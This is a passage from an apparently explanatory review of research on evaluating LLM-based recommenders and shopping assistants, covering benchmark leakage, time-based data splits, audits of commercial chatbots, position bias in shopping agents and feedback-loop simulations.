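In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied leakage by causing it deliberately. They trained a copy of Vicuna-7B, an open LLM, on a random 10% of the dataset they would later use for testing, including some of the test cases. They also trained it on equally large samples from six unrelated datasets, covering subjects such as news, music and visits to places. They then built seven recommenders on the clean model and the same seven on the contaminated copy, with identical settings.

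They measured accuracy with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a recommender scores a randomly chosen liked item higher than a randomly chosen disliked one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect recommender gets 1.

| Recommender | MovieLens, clean | MovieLens, leaked | Amazon-Book, clean | Amazon-Book, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 0.5621 | 0.5034 | 0.5542 | 0.5011 |
| Prompt4NR | 0.7021 | 0.6515 | 0.7168 | 0.6275 |
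| TALLRec | 0.7036 | 0.6215 | 0.7302 | 0.7758 |
| PersonPrompt | 0.7151 | 0.6914 | 0.7209 | 0.7712 |
| CoLLM-DIN | 0.7184 | 0.7512 | 0.8186 | 0.7814 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.7228 | 0.7685 | 0.8034 | 0.8351 |
| BinLLM | 0.7379 | 0.7823 | 0.8207 | 0.7456 |

The first three recommenders rely on the language model alone, and the other four also give it information from collaborative filtering. Six of the 14 scores rose and eight fell. On Amazon-Book, BinLLM dropped from first place to fifth, and PersonPrompt, which had scored 0.10 lower than BinLLM, ended up scoring higher.

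The results were mixed partly because the leak had two components with opposite effects. Zhang and colleagues tested each one separately on MovieLens, using newly drawn samples.

| Recommender | Clean | Only MovieLens data leaked | Only unrelated data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.7036 | 0.8795 | 0.5234 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.7228 | 0.8234 | 0.6345 |
| BinLLM | 0.7379 | 0.8456 | 0.6234 |

The related leak raised every score and moved TALLRec from last to first. To check whether the model had learned something general about films or had memorised answers, the researchers split the test cases into leaked and unleaked ones. BinLLM's AUC rose by 29.3% on the leaked cases, to 0.959, but by only 2.6% on the others. On Amazon-Book, the increases were 11.1% and 1.0%. This is good evidence that most of the improvement came from memorisation.

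The size of the overall gain is harder to explain. AUC compares liked cases with disliked ones. If a random tenth of the test set leaked, the model has seen neither case in 81% of these comparisons. Even if BinLLM got every comparison between a seen and an unseen case right, its overall AUC on MovieLens would be about 0.80, below the published 0.846. Either the separately drawn samples differed a lot or more of the test set leaked than the design implies.

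The harm from unrelated data may have little to do with leakage. Adding data from Epinions, which has the same format as the MovieLens histories, barely changed the scores. Adding music tags from Last.fm or product attributes from Amazon-Sports lowered them, probably because training a small model on text in a different format just before building a recommender on it interferes with the task.

### From deliberate to accidental leaks

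The experiment shows that training on test cases can raise a model's score a lot without making it a much better recommender, and that a leak can change which system scores highest. It doesn't show how often accidental leaks have happened or how much they changed scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Vicuna on histories written as titles, followed by the next title, immediately before the recommendation training. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, the raw MovieLens files, which identify films by number in the ratings, might appear among trillions of words of other text.

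The paper argues that its results are a lower bound, because its experiments trained only a small set of added parameters and full training can memorise more. This is true if both kinds of training focus equally on the leaked data. Pretraining focuses on it less, so an accidental leak could easily have a smaller effect than the paper reports.

Scores also changed less with larger models. When the researchers repeated the mixed leak with BinLLM on Llama 3.1 70B, AUC fell by 1.4% on MovieLens and rose by 1.5% on Amazon-Book. They report one result per condition, so changes this small could be ordinary variation between training runs.

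Leakage can distort some comparisons more than others. If researchers test two prompts on the same model, any test data the model has memorized is available to both, although one prompt may bring out more of it. If they compare an LLM with a conventional recommender, only the LLM could have been trained on the test data.

### Learning from the future

A recommender can also learn too much from the log itself, because leave-one-out ignores the order of events between people. Suppose that three people watched these films:

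| User | Events used for training | Hidden test event |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | January: film P | March: film Q |
| Ben | April: P, May: Q | August: R |
| Chloe | June: P, July: Q | December: S |

To predict what Ana watched after P, the model can learn from Ben and Chloe, who both watched Q next. But they watched Q in May and July, and Ana's test event was in March. A recommender running in March could not have had data on those views.

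A single cut-off date prevents this. If researchers put the cut-off at the start of July, the model trains on everything from January to June and must predict Chloe's choices in July and December and Ben's in August. It can still learn that people go from P to Q, because Ana and Ben had done so by then. However, Ana drops out of the test because she watched nothing after June.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, looked for this effect in three shopping datasets by counting how many item-to-item steps in the test data also appeared in the training data. They concluded that leave-one-out testing is somewhat easier than the problem a live system would face. The two kinds of split gave similar results on the third dataset, which covers only 18 days, leaving little time for behaviour to change.

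*Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of 75 recent papers on recommenders that predict the next item still used leave-one-out. Only 7% combined a cut-off date with a target that suited this task. Mancino and colleagues found that similar names for splits can refer to different procedures, so a paper's label isn't always a reliable guide to how it split the data.

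### How the split changes the winner

Gusak and colleagues trained 320 versions of three neural recommenders on eight datasets and ranked them under several kinds of data split. In their most realistic test, they set a cut-off date and had the models predict each later event in turn from everything the user had done before it. They used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking from this test with the others.

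| Test | Average agreement with the realistic test |
|---|---|
| Cut-off, one random later event per user | 0.91 |
| Cut-off, each user's last event | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Cut-off, each user's first later event | 0.62 |
| Cut-off, all later events at once | 0.43 |

A tau of 0.71 means leave-one-out reversed about one in seven pairs of versions. However, when only the best version of each type of recommender was compared, leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the realistic test. The choice of test event caused the larger reversals. On MovieLens-1M, the recommender that won the realistic test came last when the target was all later events at once. A cut-off date alone therefore doesn't make a test realistic. None of the recommenders was LLM-based, so these results don't show whether a leaky split helps LLMs more or less than other recommenders.

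MovieLens-1M is poorly suited to tests that split data by time. Most of its ratings come early, so a cut-off that reserves the last 10% of ratings for testing makes the test period 790 days out of 1,038. *SplitLight* (2026) describes another problem in two shopping datasets, where all the users after such a cut-off are new and the model has no earlier history for them. *Yambda-5B* (2025) uses a more realistic design, testing on a single day and leaving a 30-minute gap after the training data to imitate the delay before a new model goes live.

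Even a careful cut-off in the log controls only part of the information available to an LLM. If the log stops in 2018 and the model's pretraining included text from 2024, the model may have learned which films became classics and which products failed. Researchers can't remove that information from the LLM by moving the cut-off in the log.

### Requests that change after deployment

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies changes in what people ask, one of the three kinds of distribution shift. For this it uses WildChat, a collection of real messages people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper's framework, LENS, covers LLMs in general, not recommenders.

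One study grouped English-language messages by time, type of user and location. It then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 sets of messages and answers, making 81 models. GPT-4o compared each one's answers with those of a model trained on data that matched the test messages and judged which were better.

The study used MAUVE to measure how much the messages had changed. This score is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

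| What differed from the test messages | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The "average loss" of 73% in the paper's summary is the share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost, averaged over all three kinds of change. It is not a 73% drop in accuracy. For time alone, the older models lost 44% of comparisons, won 37%, and tied the rest. Losses tended to grow as the gap between training and testing lengthened.

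Even the effect of time is hard to isolate. The matched model trained on messages through the test month, so its data overlapped with the older model's, which probably made the two more alike. But WildChat contains answers from several OpenAI models, and if the later answers came from better models, the matched model learned from better examples as well as more recent requests.

The size of a shift was also a poor predictor of how much it hurt performance. Measured by MAUVE, messages from different types of user were more alike than messages from different periods, but the models lost about twice as many comparisons when the type of user changed as when the period did. A company that monitored its shopping assistant only with a score like MAUVE could miss a harmful change in who was using it.

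In a small sample of messages the researchers read, later ones tended to be longer and give more detailed instructions. Shoppers may similarly move from "a good tent" to a list of requirements as they get used to an assistant, but LENS didn't test this. LENS also used small models trained on thousands of messages, and a large general-purpose model may cope better with unfamiliar requests.

### Items that are new to the log

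LLMs should have an advantage with new items because they can read a product's description, whereas collaborative filtering has nothing to learn from until someone buys the product. *ItemRAG* (2025) tested this with a recommender that gives an LLM information about items people buy together. It took the correct answers for 1,000 users and deleted every record of those items from the training data and the recommender's database. Accuracy fell by only 1% on average.

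In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested naturally new items by splitting five datasets by date, so that many test items had no interactions in the training period. They compared Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, with the best conventional method on candidate lists that always included the right item. They also measured how often a conventional retriever's own list of 200 candidates included it.

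| Dataset | Test items new to the log | Best conventional Hit@10, item supplied | Qwen3-32B Hit@10, item supplied | Right item among 200 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 91% | 0.093 | 0.169 | 4.6% |
| Video games | 70% | 0.233 | 0.211 | 4.7% |
| Films | 64% | 0.602 | 0.190 | 13.8% |
| Art supplies | 35% | 0.252 | 0.141 | 4.6% |
| Restaurants | 32% | 0.274 | 0.089 | 22.9% |

The LLM did much better on news, where nearly everything was new and the articles had plenty of text. It lost on the other four datasets. In a complete system, where the retriever had to find the item first, LLM ranking put the right item in the top ten for at most 1.4% of users. The new items that an LLM might handle best were often missing from the list it was given to rank, because most retrievers depend on past interactions.

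The film result also suggests that having a famous dataset on the web is not enough to guarantee an LLM a high score. The LLMs that Di Palma and colleagues tested easily beat conventional recommenders on MovieLens-1M, but Qwen3-32B scored less than a third as much as the best conventional recommender on the larger MovieLens-20M. The two tests used different models, candidates and baselines, so the contrast doesn't disprove memorisation.

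Neither test shows how LLMs handle items that appeared after their training, because a product deleted from a log may still be in the model's pretraining data. Dong and colleagues' newest dataset dates from 2023, and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining data could include information about any of the items treated as new.

### Accuracy in later periods

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of decay, though its model, HSTU, isn't a text-based LLM. HSTU was trained on interactions from before 2022 and tested on later ones. It kept 97% of its initial accuracy after a week and 92% to 94% after a month, with substantial further losses after one and three years.

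An LLM that has never trained on the log may lose accuracy at a different rate. It has learned no purchase patterns from the log that could go out of date, and the prompt can include what the person bought yesterday. But its knowledge of products and fashions still stops at its training date. A fine-tuned LLM can have both problems. *RAIE* (2026) describes regular full retraining as common for conventional recommenders but prohibitively costly for LLM-based ones. If so, a company may keep an LLM in service for longer between updates, and a benchmark run on launch day would overstate its average accuracy by more.

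### Testing on data from after the training date

The most direct remedy for leaked test data is to test the LLM on choices people made after its training ended. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports a similar test in scientific prediction, in which five LLMs received 100 examples from each of six datasets released after the models' training cutoffs. The LLMs explained 76% to 90% of the variation in the outcomes, compared with 83% to 85% for the best conventional methods. Memorising the datasets can't account for these results, but three of the datasets were new records from bicycle-hire and bus services that had published similar data for years.

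Comparable tests of LLM-based recommenders are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues proposed one but did not run it. A good version would separate the age of the user's choice from that of the item, because either the choice or the item can be older or newer than the model.

| Test case | Could the model have seen this choice? | Could it have read about the item in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Old choice, old item | Yes | Yes |
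| New choice, old item | No | Yes |
| New choice, new item | No | No |

A drop in accuracy from the first row to the second could mean that the model had memorised old choices, or that people's tastes had become harder to predict. Running a conventional recommender on the same cases, retrained up to the same date, would help to distinguish these explanations, because it could not have memorised those choices in pretraining. A further drop in the third row would suggest that the LLM relies on pretraining knowledge of familiar items. Using that knowledge is legitimate, since a deployed model can use it too, but it won't help with products released next month.

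*Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that newer models may train on test data that older models had not seen. Keeping the test private, as the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) does, slows this leakage, but other researchers then can't inspect the cases or rerun the test.

Benchmarks can also replace their data regularly. LiveBench, a general LLM benchmark described in *Position* (2026), replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. A recommender benchmark could do the same with recent purchases and a cut-off date for each round. To measure decay, researchers would also need to keep testing one unchanged model, because a provider's update could itself change the score. Each new log would still record only users' responses to what the platform had shown them, and those responses would reflect any changes in taste that its recommender had helped to cause.

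## Tests of commercial assistants: rewording, logged-in users and model updates

Shoppers who ask an AI for advice usually use a finished product such as ChatGPT, which combines a model with web search, memory of past chats and instructions that users can't see. A benchmark run on a log leaves all of this out. Researchers can include at least some of it by sending requests to a commercial system and recording the replies, a method called auditing. Most audits have no hidden purchase to serve as the right answer, so they change one condition and measure how much the recommendations change, rather than scoring accuracy.

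### Rewording a product request

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, published in May 2026, Will Jack and three colleagues sent product questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each company's web search tool on. They started with about 20 questions on business software, professional services and consumer products, and wrote roughly five variants of each. They ran every variant 20 times in each of three set-ups, for about 6,000 runs in total: the OpenAI model at low reasoning effort, the same model at high effort, and Claude at low effort.

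To measure how much the lists vary even when the question stays the same, they ran another 50 questions in four set-ups. Each question ran 30 times within a day in each set-up, for 6,000 more runs. Two other LLMs read every answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both agreed that it was. The last column of the table below converts the similarity into the number of brands that two lists of ten would share.

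| What changed between two runs | Jaccard similarity | Shared brands, lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 to 0.61 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| The company whose model answered | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| Cosmetic wording | 0.288 | 4.5 |
| An added constraint | 0.135 | 2.4 |

The last row is not evidence of a fault, because the added constraints change the request. They include asking for customer-management software (CRM) in Germany instead of Britain, or for a start-up with fewer than 50 staff. An assistant that gave the same list every time would be ignoring part of what the buyer wrote. Nobody knows how similar the lists should be, so 0.135 could be too low, too high or about right. This group also includes translations into other languages, which arguably should change the list less, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

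In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) similarly accept answers that vary for a legitimate reason in the user's situation, but object to variation between requests that mean the same thing. By that standard, only the changes that follow cosmetic rewording are clear evidence of a problem. Someone who types "top CRM" instead of "best CRM" wants the same thing, yet more than half the list changes, about as much as when the same question goes to a different company's model.

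Even then, the new list may serve the buyer just as well. If ten products were equally good and an assistant picked five at random each time, two lists would have an average similarity of only 0.35. But random picking would affect reruns as much as rewordings, so it can't explain the gap between them. Rewording the question may lead the search tool to different web pages. This is plausible because the sites it returned varied even between identical requests, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied between rewordings.

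The size of the gap is uncertain because the reruns used different questions from the rewordings. If the 20 reworded questions concerned markets with more competing brands, their lists would vary more even without rewording. Jack and colleagues ran each variant 20 times, so they could have calculated a baseline for the same questions, but they don't report one. Wording probably does matter, because the effect would disappear only if that baseline were close to 0.29, far below the 0.50 to 0.61 for the other questions.

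Raising the reasoning effort made little difference. The similarity between reruns rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for the OpenAI model and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude. For rewordings, it changed by at most 0.05, but only GPT-5.4-mini was tested this way at both effort levels, so the result may not hold for larger models.

All four authors work at Unusual, a company that publishes research on how AI assistants recommend brands. They argue that tools for tracking how often assistants mention a brand, such as those from Profound, Otterly and Semrush, are unreliable because they use a small fixed set of prompts. Unusual could gain commercially if customers accepted that argument, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The paper describes its methods in enough detail for others to attempt one.

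### Repeating a request in the consumer app

Jack and colleagues queried the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' programs use a model, while most shoppers use an app or website. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested both APIs and websites in September 2026, using 117 product questions that real people had typed into chatbots. They sent each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites while logged out, to the matching APIs, and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview.

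Across repeats of the same question, the recommended products had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.178 in ChatGPT, 0.287 in Gemini and 0.421 in AI Overviews. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overviews answer.

ChatGPT's figure is lower than the 0.288 that Jack and colleagues found after rewording, but the two aren't directly comparable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared products instead of brands, and they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, which lowers the similarity. Their repeats were also typically about two hours apart and came from different internet addresses. Still, if answers vary this much without any rewording, the exact wording may account for a smaller share of the variation in the app than in the API. Testing this would require rewording questions in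 the app, which neither paper did.

The audit also recorded how the systems present their advice, which a ranking score does not measure. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the system, some repeats called a product the best and others did not. A shopper who asked only once would see a confident pick and could not tell that the next answer might be different.

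For the same question, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their cited web domains in common, compared with 26.0% for two requests to the website. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 29.8%. An API test is therefore a poor guide to the sources that users see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't publish the same comparison for recommended products, so how much those differ between website and API is unknown. They also couldn't confirm that ChatGPT's website and API ran the same model.

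### The same prompt in logged-in accounts

Logged-out tests miss personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and companies. The researchers then sent the same prompts through the APIs, without any account or memory, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had asked participants to use.

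Answers varied more between logged-in users than between API calls on all nine recommendation prompts, by all three measures of variety. When asked for companies the user might like, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In logged-in sessions, the figures were 35% and 37%.

An offline test for popularity bias would therefore have exaggerated how often the assistant recommended the same few companies to everyone. It would also have made the assistant look more consistent than it was, since a developer who saw Tesla in 93% of the answers would expect most users to see it too. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they liked the recommendations, so it's unclear whether the logged-in answers were better.

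According to a preprint of the same paper, 1,606 people started the survey but only 800 finished it, partly because some were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account. The researchers also checked 32 working links to participants' chats and found earlier conversation in four, although the instructions called for a new chat each time. These problems could affect the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain a drop from 93% to 35%.

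It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from personalisation, because the API and the app differ in other ways. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, addresses this. It compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine general benchmarks, with memory and chat history switched off. The team sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, in five separate trials.

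Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps than through the API, and repeated answers to a question agreed slightly less often (94.8% of the time, against 96.9%). On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% against 93.9%). A company that used the API scores to choose the less biased model for its staff to use in the app could have picked the wrong one.

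The researchers tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding published versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps' but barely changed the accuracy gap. The apps may also have run slightly different versions of the models. None of the nine benchmarks tests recommendations, so the follow-up doesn't show how much of the drop for Tesla was due to the app and how much to personalisation. Running the nine recommendation prompts in the same accounts with memory on and then off would separate the two effects.

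The first of Wang, Ho and Koyejo's two proposals is to include simulated users, which they call sock puppets, in ordinary benchmarks. They tried three kinds. The kind that produced the most varied answers gave the model a short description of an invented person, and it often produced even more variety than real accounts did. Simulated users are useful, but they could produce the right amount of variety with the wrong recommendations, so researchers would need real accounts to calibrate them.

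Second, they propose that AI companies give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, and explain how personalisation works. European law may help. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which requires independent audits and access to data for researchers. It is not yet clear whether that access will include such profiles.

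### Moving products around a page

AI agents can also choose products on a shopper's behalf. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to test them. The shop shows an agent eight real Amazon products in two rows of four and asks it to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. This let them separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality.

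They then fitted a model that predicts each choice from the product, its position and its other features. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how often each agent would choose a product in a given position if all eight were identical. Without position bias, every share would be 12.5%.

| Agent | Favourite position | Share there | Share at top left | Share in its least favoured position |
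|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | 37% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | 13% | 6% |

All three agents favoured the top row but preferred different columns, so no single layout would be neutral for all of them. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price. The agents also missed some obvious bargains. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials.

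The researchers then added the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." This made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1. Gemini's preference for the top row weakened, but its preference for the third column grew. Replacing the page with a plain text list didn't remove the bias either, so the bias can't come only from how the agents read the screenshot. In earlier experiments on public datasets, reordering the candidates in a prompt had similar effects.

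ACES is still a simplified shop, where all eight products fit on one screen and the agent can't open a product page or search again. The large percentages in the table also apply only to identical products, where position should matter most.

### When the model changes

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the released version, and the researchers reran part of their experiment with the same products. Moving a product to the top row lowered its odds of selection by about 7% with the preview but raised them by about 80% with the released version. Because the preview's preference for the bottom row was so weak, the change is better described as going from almost no row preference to a strong one than as a reversal.

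Sales would have changed a lot too. A Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of their category's purchases. The most frequently chosen brand changed in categories such as office lamps and toilet paper. In those categories, an audit of the preview would have given the wrong top brand as soon as the released version replaced it, even though neither the products nor what people wanted had changed.

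A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew significantly between early August and late September 2025, while Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that many updates are unannounced, so even results for a named model can become outdated. An auditor who repeats the same requests every month can detect such changes, but can't tell from the answers alone whether the company changed the model, the search tool or the hidden instructions.

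### Position effects in newer tests

Newer models have replaced all three ACES agents, so the positions those agents favoured are mainly of historical interest. The more important question is whether position still matters, and results from 2026 experiments are mixed.

Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with agents based on five LLMs and compared them with field data on human shoppers. Both groups were less likely to view lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller for the agents, which also searched more widely. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used less reasoning effort. An agent with some position bias could therefore still be an improvement on a person who views only the top listings.

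*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), published in October, reports an audit of 113,472 trials in which a model chose between two closely matched products. Each product came first equally often, so an unbiased model would pick the first option half the time. The models tended to pick it more often, and the answers of one, Llama 3.1 8B, depended so much on position that the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models. Many of the models tested, including GPT-4o, are old, so current ones may behave differently.

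The same experiment shows that audits that only count choices can miss large differences in how strongly a sentence sways a model. The researchers added a sales claim or similar sentence to one product's description, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time in all six versions of the test, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Averaging can also conceal a position bias. If each product is listed first equally often, a model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time and appear to have no preference between them.

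*CAVEAT* (2026) had agents search a simulated shop where one purchase was best. With no attempts to steer it, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort made the best purchase in all 60 runs. When the researchers used eight common sales tactics together, the rate fell to 51.7%. Tested one at a time, sponsored placement and preferential ranking caused the largest drops, apparently because the agent stopped searching too early. Scarcity claims and trust signals had only small effects on their own.

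This result is better evidence of harm than a changed list, because the agent bought something worse. It may also explain why position had so little effect in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, which puts all the options in the prompt. The agent can then compare them regardless of order, whereas one that has to search may never reach the best option. The same model might do better with more reasoning effort, since the CAVEAT test used low effort, where Wadi and Ma found the strongest position effects on choice.

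### What a buyer would add

Audits can cover conditions that a public dataset can't, such as requests that people typed, products currently on sale, and the search tools and hidden instructions of a working assistant. They can also randomise what the assistant sees, as ACES did. But each audit includes only some of these conditions. ACES and CAVEAT used simulated shops, and Jack and colleagues used APIs. Audits of shops' own assistants seem scarcer, although LLM Spirals of Delusion cites a 2025 test of Amazon's Rufus for dialect bias.

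Almost none of these audits includes someone who wants to buy something, which is the larger gap. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used real accounts, but they wrote the questions themselves, and the participants had no reason to act on the answers. An audit can show that two people with the same need got different tents, but not whether either of them returned the tent or whether the person with the less popular one was happier with it.

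Using an LLM to judge satisfaction doesn't reliably fill this gap. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) collected real users' opinions of personalised research reports and tested whether four LLM judges could predict them. The judges did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common verdict. Research reports differ from shopping lists, but both depend on what a particular person wants.

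Experiments with real buyers can lead to different conclusions than counts of choices alone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted it than when it was simply placed in search results. An audit that counted only choices would report strong commercial influence. But participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep theirs. Perhaps the sponsored books suited them well enough, or perhaps a choice between a book and a dollar is too crude to detect a slightly worse match.

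## Closed-loop simulations of feedback

An audit ends when the assistant replies, so it can't show what happens once a recommender retrains on what shoppers do next. Researchers study this feedback loop with simulated users because few of them can run it for months on a live platform with several competing recommenders.

### One turn of the loop

A closed-loop simulation starts from a real or invented log and repeats the same steps:

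1. Train the recommender on the log so far.
2. Recommend a list of items to each active user.
3. Simulate each user's response.
4. Add the responses to the log, as though real people had made them.
5. Retrain the recommender and return to step 2.

The third step needs an assumption about how people behave, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles, and the log contains 60 sales of the first and 40 of the second. The recommender always shows the one with more sales, and 100 new shoppers arrive each round. Those who ignore the recommendation split evenly between the two kettles.

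| Shoppers who follow the recommendation | First kettle's share in the log | After one round | After two rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| Half | 60% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| None | 60% | 55% | 53% | 50% |

Every row uses the same log and the same recommender. The researcher chose the share of followers, which determines whether the second kettle disappears. This share corresponds to the feedback strength in performative prediction, which a researcher can't infer from a single log.

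*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), which reports the best-known early result, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared conventional recommenders with an ideal one that knew those tastes exactly. The ideal recommender served as a control because people with shared tastes should make some of the same choices. After a single round of training, users with similar tastes chose slightly more of the same items than they would have under the ideal recommender, but the effect soon faded. With retraining in every round, their choices kept growing more alike, without a matching gain in the value they got from them. Users who got the least value had generally become most like their nearest neighbour.

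### Feeding an LLM its own recommendations

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, ran the loop with three systems that use LLMs in different roles.

| System | Model | What the LLM does |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-Item Aug | GPT-4o | Invents interactions with items that have none, as extra training data |
| LLMRec | GPT-4o | Writes profiles of users and items for a conventional recommender |
| A-LLMRec | OPT-6.7B | Produces the recommendations |

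Only A-LLMRec is an LLM-based recommender in the sense used here.

The researchers used MovieLens-1M, Amazon books and Yelp businesses. They trained each system on the earlier part of the log and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, every user who was active in the log got as many recommendations as they had actually consumed items. The simulation then recorded all the recommended items as consumed and retrained the system.

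A-LLMRec often recommended things that were not in the catalogue:

| Dataset | Items recommended | Not in the catalogue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 104,540 | 4.07% | "Golden Boy, The (1986)" |
| Amazon books | 440,917 | 7.40% | "Hyperion (Hyperspace)" |
| Yelp | 52,027 | 13.14% | "BistroChili's" |

Some of these look like garbled versions of real names. *Hyperion* is a real novel, so a more forgiving matching rule might have accepted it. The rates are also weak evidence about current systems. OPT-6.7B is a small model that Meta released in 2022, and even GPT-4o, itself now old, rarely invented titles in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues repeated part of their work with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, but they used these models only to write profiles and other training content, and kept OPT-6.7B as the recommender. Developers can also prevent invented titles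 by restricting the model's output to the catalogue.

The profiles had a different problem, which was that LLMRec guessed users' characteristics and passed the guesses to the recommender as facts. It inferred occupations from the films users had watched, and 93.16% of its answers for MovieLens users were wrong. It was also wrong about age for 73.68% of users and about gender for 25.35%. Random guessing among MovieLens's 21 occupation categories would be wrong about 95% of the time, and always answering "male" would be wrong for 28% of users in Goksu and colleagues' MovieLens sample. GPT-4o therefore did little better than crude guessing on occupation and gender, probably because a list of films contains little information about someone's job. It also called many users film critics, an occupation that MovieLens doesn't list, so those answers could never count as correct.

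The mistaken guesses about users persisted through retraining but didn't get much worse. Errors about occupation stayed just above 93% in later periods, and the share of inferred users who were male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. However, the tendency to favour popular items grew over the five periods.

### What the growing distance between groups means

A-LLMRec represents each user as a vector learned from the user's history. Park and colleagues sorted users into two groups by their vectors in the fifth period, then traced the same groups back to the first. On MovieLens, the distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 in the first period to 9.29 in the fifth. When they ran the same loop with LightGCN, a conventional recommender, the separation was much weaker or absent. They describe the growing separation as a form of polarisation.

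Some growth in the distance between the groups is almost inevitable with this method, because the researchers formed the groups from the final vectors. If you sort adults into tall and short groups, the height gap between the groups will usually have been smaller in childhood. The LightGCN comparison is a useful control for this, but it doesn't rule out a change of scale. If retraining made all of A-LLMRec's vectors longer, the distance would grow even if the users' relative positions stayed the same. Dividing the distance by the typical spread within each group would test for this.

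The groups also don't match any obvious division between users. Their members had watched nearly the same mix of genres and got similar proportions of popular and obscure films, whereas LightGCN's two groups did differ in taste. The result therefore shows a change inside the model, and showing that users were seeing increasingly different films would take further evidence.

Park and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, meaning how heavily it weighs each item in a user's history when making a recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users in each period, the item with the most weight was one the simulation had added. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies on its own earlier output.

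### When users consume only half of what they are shown

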